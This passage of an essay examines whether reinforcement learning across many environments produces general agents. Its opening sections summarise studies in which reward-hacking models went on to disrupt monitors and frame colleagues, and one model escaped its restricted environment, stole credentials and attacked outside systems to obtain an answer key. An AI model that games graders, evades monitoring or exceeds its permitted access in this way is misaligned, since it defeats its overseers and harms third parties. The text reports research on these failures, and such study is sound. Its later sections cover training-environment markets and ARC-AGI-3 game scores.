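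In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of whether learning such tricks affects a model's behaviour elsewhere. They told models about possible hacks, either in the prompt or through extra training on synthetic documents, then trained them with reinforcement learning on programming tasks where the hacks worked. Models that learned to hack also misbehaved in six tests unrelated to those tasks.

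In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute on four open models with 7 to 120 billion weights. They did so because outsiders couldn't tell whether the result depended on Anthropic's private models and training. In one version, the prompt described the hacks and instructed the model not to use them, but all four models learned to use them in most settings. In another, the models first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the hacks. Two models from the Olmo family then learned to hack, but two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family did not.

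These are the rates of misbehaviour in the Olmo models after the document training and reinforcement learning:

| Model | Overall | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, first run | 12.8% | 4% | 65% |
| 7 billion weights, second run | 10.0% | 10% | 39% |
| 32 billion weights, first run | 6.3% | 9% | 25% |
| 32 billion weights, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

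One test accounts for most of the overall increase. Golechha and colleagues also trained comparison models in the same way with the hacks disabled. The larger Olmo model clearly misbehaved more than its comparison model, but the evidence for the smaller one was weaker because its comparison model had also come to misbehave more. When the researchers combined the documents with the prompts, the largest GPT-OSS model learned to hack, but its overall rate of misbehaviour fell. A flawed reward on programming tasks can therefore change how a model behaves in unrelated situations, but not reliably.

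Anthropic's 2026 follow-up, *training a misaligned reward seeker*, used many more environments. Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a model the size of Claude Opus in 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get the answer key. The model they started from never made unauthorised attacks. But the trained model appeared to behave well when there was no clear grader or no rewarded way to misbehave. The researchers tentatively suggest that reward hacking in training contributed to real incidents in 2026 in which AI agents attacked outside systems.

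The thesis could explain this pattern. The 80 environments set different tasks, but in all of them the model could earn reward by satisfying the checker without doing the work. A general habit of working out what the grader rewards would succeed in all 80, whereas a trick for one environment might be useless in the next. If so, varied training did make the model's behaviour general, but the model learned the wrong aim. Qi and colleagues didn't compare 80 hackable environments with five, so variety's role is a guess.

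A habit of pleasing graders doesn't obviously explain why a model would frame a colleague. The model may instead have learned from pre-training to associate cheating with other bad conduct. There is some support for this from inoculation prompting, which presents hacking as acceptable in the training prompt. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), other misbehaviour rose when models began to hack, but models trained with such prompts had misbehaviour scores similar to those of models that had never hacked, even though they still cheated and earned reward for it. The broader effect therefore seems to depend partly on whether the context presents cheating as acceptable. Teaching models through synthetic documents that hacking is acceptable didn't prevent the other misbehaviour, even though the models defended that belief under adversarial questioning.

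### Can designers vary what they haven't thought of?

One reply is that these failures come from gaps in training, which more varied environments and better checks would close. Several of the experiments support this, including the CoinRun results. Shah and colleagues also describe an agent that collected apples and could pick up shields against monsters. It trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always around, and in longer episodes it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this. In programming, a check that rejects programs that exit early serves the same purpose as level D. Adding variety needn't take much work, since a designer can vary the coin's position, its colour and the length of the level all at once.

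These fixes worked because the researchers knew what to vary. Shah and colleagues see knowing this as the main difficulty, and illustrate it with an imaginary assistant that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. She always met her friends in restaurants, so during training the assistant would have acted the same way whether its goal was to book a restaurant or to arrange the meeting she would prefer. Countless other conditions stay constant during any training period, such as the absence of a world war. It is unclear how often such constants lead an agent to pursue the wrong goal, because Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce this failure.

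Designers may not have to identify the wrong goal themselves. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used algorithms that search for levels with high regret, which is the best possible reward minus the reward the agent gets. On level D, an agent that runs to the right edge has a regret of 10, so the search would select that level for more practice. In one maze game, these methods taught the right goal when 1% of the levels separated the two goals, while random sampling needed about 10%. The strongest version, which was given the best possible score for every level, worked in all three games even when one level in 100,000 separated the goals.

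If the original supply contained no separating levels, the search could succeed only if its random edits could create some. Somebody must therefore build a generator that can move the coin, though they needn't know that its position matters. This is a real advantage for mazes, but it helps less with the scheduling assistant, because a simulator of social life would include a pandemic only if its designers had thought of something like one.

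Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the search also needs a correct reward in the cases it finds, and reward hacking violates that condition. A program that exits early gets the full reward from the flawed checker, so its measured regret is zero and gives the search no basis for selecting that problem. Adding more environments with similar flaws would give the model more practice at cheating. Better checks would address the problem more directly, but someone has to discover the cheats first. The Anthropic researchers report that hacking is very hard to eliminate from large training runs, and they expect eliminating it to get harder as models become more capable.

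Shah and colleagues also discuss keeping several policies that fit the training data and asking a person whenever the policies disagree. On level D, one policy might head for the ledge and another for the right edge, which would reveal the ambiguity even if no one had predicted it. A system that requires unanimity might ask for help too often to be useful. The system would also miss the ambiguity if every policy had learned the same wrong goal, and Langosco and colleagues' agents consistently made the same mistake when trained from different random seeds.

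## Will training in thousands of environments produce general agents?

AI companies train far larger models than the controlled experiments used, and several are betting that training in enough environments will make those models general. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) forecast that developers will move to thousands of diverse environments, and that the resulting models will adapt quickly to entirely new tasks. They compare current reinforcement learning to language modelling before GPT-3, because developers train models on narrow tasks and the models' skills break down on other tasks.

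This is the strongest version of the thesis, applied to reinforcement learning, but it is a forecast rather than a finding. The people making it have a commercial interest in it because their company, Mechanize, sells environments to AI developers.

### Ten thousand years of tasks

Barnett and colleagues measure the training that this would take by how long people would need to do the same tasks. They start from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning on about 600,000 maths problems. At five minutes each, the problems would take a person 50,000 hours, or about six years without a break. This stage of training used about 6 × 10²³ calculations. Matching what leading companies spend on pre-training would take about 6 × 10²⁶, which is a thousand times as many, so the tasks would have to grow in proportion:

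6 years × 1,000 = 6,000 years.

Because so much is uncertain, they settle on an order of magnitude, roughly 10,000 years, and compare it to the total human effort that went into making the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*.

The estimate assumes that future models will make as many attempts at each task as DeepSeek-R1 did. With ten times as many attempts per task, a tenth as many tasks would use up the same computing power. The estimate is also of how many tasks would use up a budget, not how many an agent needs before it generalises. It doesn't account for variety, so ten thousand years of maths problems would count the same as ten thousand years of work in varied environments.

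### Copying existing software

Barnett and colleagues suggest that existing software could do for reinforcement learning what the web did for language models. In their proposed method, replication training, a model gets a detailed specification of a program and writes its own version. A grader checks whether the new program behaves exactly like the original. One of their examples is an encryption tool with 10,000 lines of code. To copy it, a model has to follow long instructions precisely, notice its own earlier mistakes, and keep working until every detail is right.

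They admit that good tests take a lot of engineering work and that programmers seldom need an exact copy of anything. They also doubt that replication training alone would automate all work, because a model that became an excellent programmer might still be poor at management or at planning outside software. This second concession weakens the comparison with GPT-3, which drew attention because it could do many kinds of task.

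The steady gains in *From Repositories to Training Environments* came from something close to replication training. The test also involved rebuilding software, so the gains support the forecast for software, but the paper didn't test the forecast for entirely new tasks.

### What the laboratories are buying

For an Epoch AI newsletter, Chris Barber and JS Denain interviewed 18 people who build or buy environments. They cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Their interviewees said that a task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, so $1 billion spent only on tasks would buy between 500,000 and 5 million of them. A simple copy of a website to use as an environment costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost about $300,000.

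The number of environments a company uses is hard to interpret. Barber and Denain found that one copy of a spreadsheet program might support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often contains only one. Kolavi, Tunstall and colleagues (2026), in *The ultimate guide to RL environments*, report that Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 20 general kinds of task and Qwen3-Coder in 20,000 parallel environments, and that MiniMax trained its M2.5 model in hundreds of thousands of environments. But parallel environments may be copies of one another, and a hundred thousand software projects may all use the same commands. These totals also don't show how much worse the models would have done in unseen environments if they had trained in fewer.

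Buyers of training environments want more than variety. One researcher told Barber and Denain that tasks should resemble one another and draw on common skills. This fits Baxter's result that learning tasks together helps only if they share useful features. The founder of a company that builds environments said that maths tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities. Barber and Denain's interviewees were most concerned about reward hacking.

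Barber and Denain also quote the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote in his review of 2025 that language models trained on many checkable tasks "spontaneously develop strategies that look like 'reasoning' to humans". If he's right, developers don't have to teach each strategy separately. That is encouraging for the thesis, but doesn't show that the strategies work in environments unlike those used in training.

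Scale AI, which supplies training data to companies including Meta and Apple, sees clearer limits to generalisation. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), its head of product for environments, Chetan Rane, said that more than half of Scale's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. He said there was proof of some generalisation, "but there are fundamental limitations". He also saw models from different companies becoming less alike, as some companies concentrated on programming and others on business or consumer tasks. If training on any broad set of tasks produced a general agent, the choice of tasks would matter much less.

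Rane gave no figures for how much generalisation his company sees. Scale also has a commercial interest, though a different one from Mechanize's, because customers who believe that skills don't carry over have a reason to buy an environment for each new task.

### Tasks that cannot be repeated

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, doubts that companies can build the environments that matter most. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Patel, 2026), he writes that AI laboratories are betting that training on millions of checkable tasks across thousands of environments will teach general skills, such as making progress on an open-ended task for weeks despite mistakes. Models need vastly more practice than people do, but optimists argue that a company pays for this training once and spreads the expense over billions of uses. For them, the important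 measure is how fast the trained model learns within a single session.

Patel objects that a task has to be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that a thousand copies of the agent can attempt it from the same starting point. This is easy in programming, because each copy can have its own identical set of files. It's easy to check whether an agent has bought the right item on Amazon, but Amazon would soon block a thousand bots trying the same purchase. Patel thinks this is an underrated reason why models have been slower to learn to use websites and apps than to program.

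Developers can get round this by building copies of websites, and Patel expects rapid progress once models can build good copies themselves. He sees no such solution for training models to win an election or build a company. The result may take years, and nobody can rerun the election a thousand times to find out which decision determined the result.

If the strongest version of the thesis is right, an agent could learn to plan, notice errors and gather information in environments that are easy to repeat, then use these skills in tasks it hasn't practised, such as winning an election. Models' slow progress at using websites and apps is some evidence against this, since companies had already trained them heavily in programming and maths. But it isn't a clean test because, as Patel points out, pre-training also includes much less high-quality visual material than text, and video quickly fills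 a model's context window.

Patel calls it an open empirical question whether this training will generalise so widely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has remarked that models may get worse when given longer inputs than they were trained on. Patel takes this as a hint that practice on short tasks may not prepare a model for long ones, though he says he may be reading too much into the remark. Zhang, Neubig and Yue's arithmetic models did learn to solve longer problems than they had practised, but the increase from 14 operations to 20 is small compared with the increase from an afternoon's programming to years of running a company.

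### Games nobody has trained on

New games are a more direct test, because each has its own rules and people can usually learn them quickly. Julian Togelius of New York University and colleagues argued in a 2026 paper that AI systems are still bad at learning new games. They think reinforcement learning produces specialised systems that can fail when colours or screen positions change, according to NYU's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*. Programs that plan by simulating possible moves are more general, but they need a fast and accurate simulator, which most modern games don't provide.

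Togelius and colleagues say that if you give a language model a game it hasn't seen, "the result is almost certain failure" (quoted in Popular Science, *Humans can still beat AI at video games*). When language models succeed at a well-known game, they often depend on software built for it that interprets the screen and tracks what has happened. The researchers attribute this weakness to the training data, which contain a lot of text but few records of play. They regard programming as a game that models have mastered because it has clear rules and quick feedback and because developers have trained them heavily on it. On this view, success at programming gives little reason to expect success at other kinds of task.

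Togelius had also updated a seven-year-old game-playing benchmark to test language models. In NYU's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, he said that all of them "absolutely suck" at playing the games.

He and his colleagues propose a much harder test, in which a system must learn any of the 100 most popular games on Steam or Apple's App Store in about the time a person would need, without having trained on it before. Popular Science cites DeepMind's SIMA 2 as a sign of progress, since it can play some three-dimensional games it wasn't specifically trained on. The researchers still consider such systems well short of a human player.

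### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released a collection of 135 small games to measure how well an AI system copes with unfamiliar rules (*ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has up to seven actions, such as pressing a key or selecting a cell. It gets no instructions, so it has to work out the goal and what the actions do by trying things, then use what it has learned on a series of harder levels. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help, and they contain no words or familiar symbols.

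The designers also tried to make each game different from the rest. They asked whether a single program could solve two games and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If so, the games probably had too much in common.

The foundation publishes 25 of the games as a demonstration and keeps 110 hidden. The hidden games are harder and use mostly different mechanics, so a model that has only learned the public games shouldn't do well on them. Companies' models are tested on 55 of the hidden games.

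The score depends on how many actions a player needs as well as on whether it succeeds. For each completed level, it is roughly

(actions a person needed / actions the AI needed)²,

with a cap to stop one very short solution from raising the average too much. Later levels count for more. If a person needs 10 actions and a model needs 20, the model gets 25% for that level. The person in this comparison is a fairly strong first-time player, chosen from those who finished the level.

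The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished every level. It dropped the games that didn't meet this standard.

At the benchmark's release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.50%. (The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the scores first published, the highest of which was 0.37%.) The harsh scoring formula only partly explains the low scores. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as a person, and a level finished right at that limit earns about 4%. A model that finished every level that slowly would therefore score about 4% overall, so Opus 4.6 must have left most of them unfinished.

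### Six months of progress

Scores then rose very quickly:

| Month in 2026 | Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider's own context management | 99.9% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for keeping track of the situation. Blind search doesn't explain Astra's result. By contrast, the winning program in a 2025 trial competition used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the screen, and explored as much as it could to find a solution by chance. It scored 12.58% on three hidden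 games.

Astra's two scores come from different harnesses. With the standard one, a model can carry forward only the notes it saves. The other harness preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the record when it gets long. With Astra's reasoning set to "high" both times, switching from the standard harness to the other raised its score from 54.8% to 99.9%.

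OpenAI had already raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score with similar settings, as *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes. The model reached 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, compared with an official score of 7.8%. OpenAI calls this a tripling, so its own starting figure must have been higher than the official one. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts such settings if they weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3, are available to every customer, and are reported along with the cost.

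By September 2026, "almost certain failure" therefore no longer described language models playing this kind of unfamiliar game. Success on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show that a model could pass Togelius and colleagues' own test, which uses popular commercial games that can require fast reactions and many hours of play.

### What caused the rise?

The hidden games have new rules, so these scores are much better evidence of generalisation than a high score on new Procgen levels. However, all the games share a format, with the same grid and the same few controls. The scores also don't show that training in more environments caused the improvement, because companies disclose little about how they train their leading models. Better pre-training and larger networks could have contributed.

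Some of the improvement needs no further training. On the standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% at its medium reasoning setting and 62.7% at its maximum. Both tests used the same weights, so more varied training can't explain the difference.

A company may also have trained its model on games made to resemble ARC-AGI-3. The foundation suspects that something like this happened with its earlier benchmarks, which were puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. A company can have a model invent and solve new puzzles of the same kind, check the solutions with a program and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After training on millions of these, few test puzzles would be very unfamiliar to the model. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model used the benchmark's usual code for colours, such as 3 for green, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the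 benchmark.

It is also unclear which training produced Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize credits the score to stronger logical reasoning, but that doesn't identify the training behind it, and Anthropic hasn't explained the gain. The company developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games, though there is no proof that it did.

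The researcher Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, his private collection of interactive puzzle games. It improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is what one would expect if Anthropic had trained Opus 5 on games of this type. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad result could be an isolated lapse, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games even though its total score was far lower. Both agree that Opus 5 improved across Witness as a whole, so some of its progress extends beyond ARC-AGI-3.

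The foundation calls training on lookalike games "domain-specific overfitting" and tries to discount it, because it wants to measure how a model handles something its developers didn't prepare it for. But the same training could support the thesis. If a company trained a model in thousands of grid games with different rules, and the model then solved hidden games with other rules, varied environments would have produced generalisation to new ones, though only within one family of games. To count this as evidence, outsiders would need to know what the training games were and how well the model did when trained on fewer of them.

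Ning expects companies to concentrate training on ARC-AGI-3 first and then on a wider range of reasoning tasks as researchers add harder cases. He compares this with programming, where models moved from short exercises to contests and then to work on real software. If he's right, models will become more general by learning one kind of task after another. That would be closer to Rane's description of the industry than to the sudden change that Barnett and colleagues predict.
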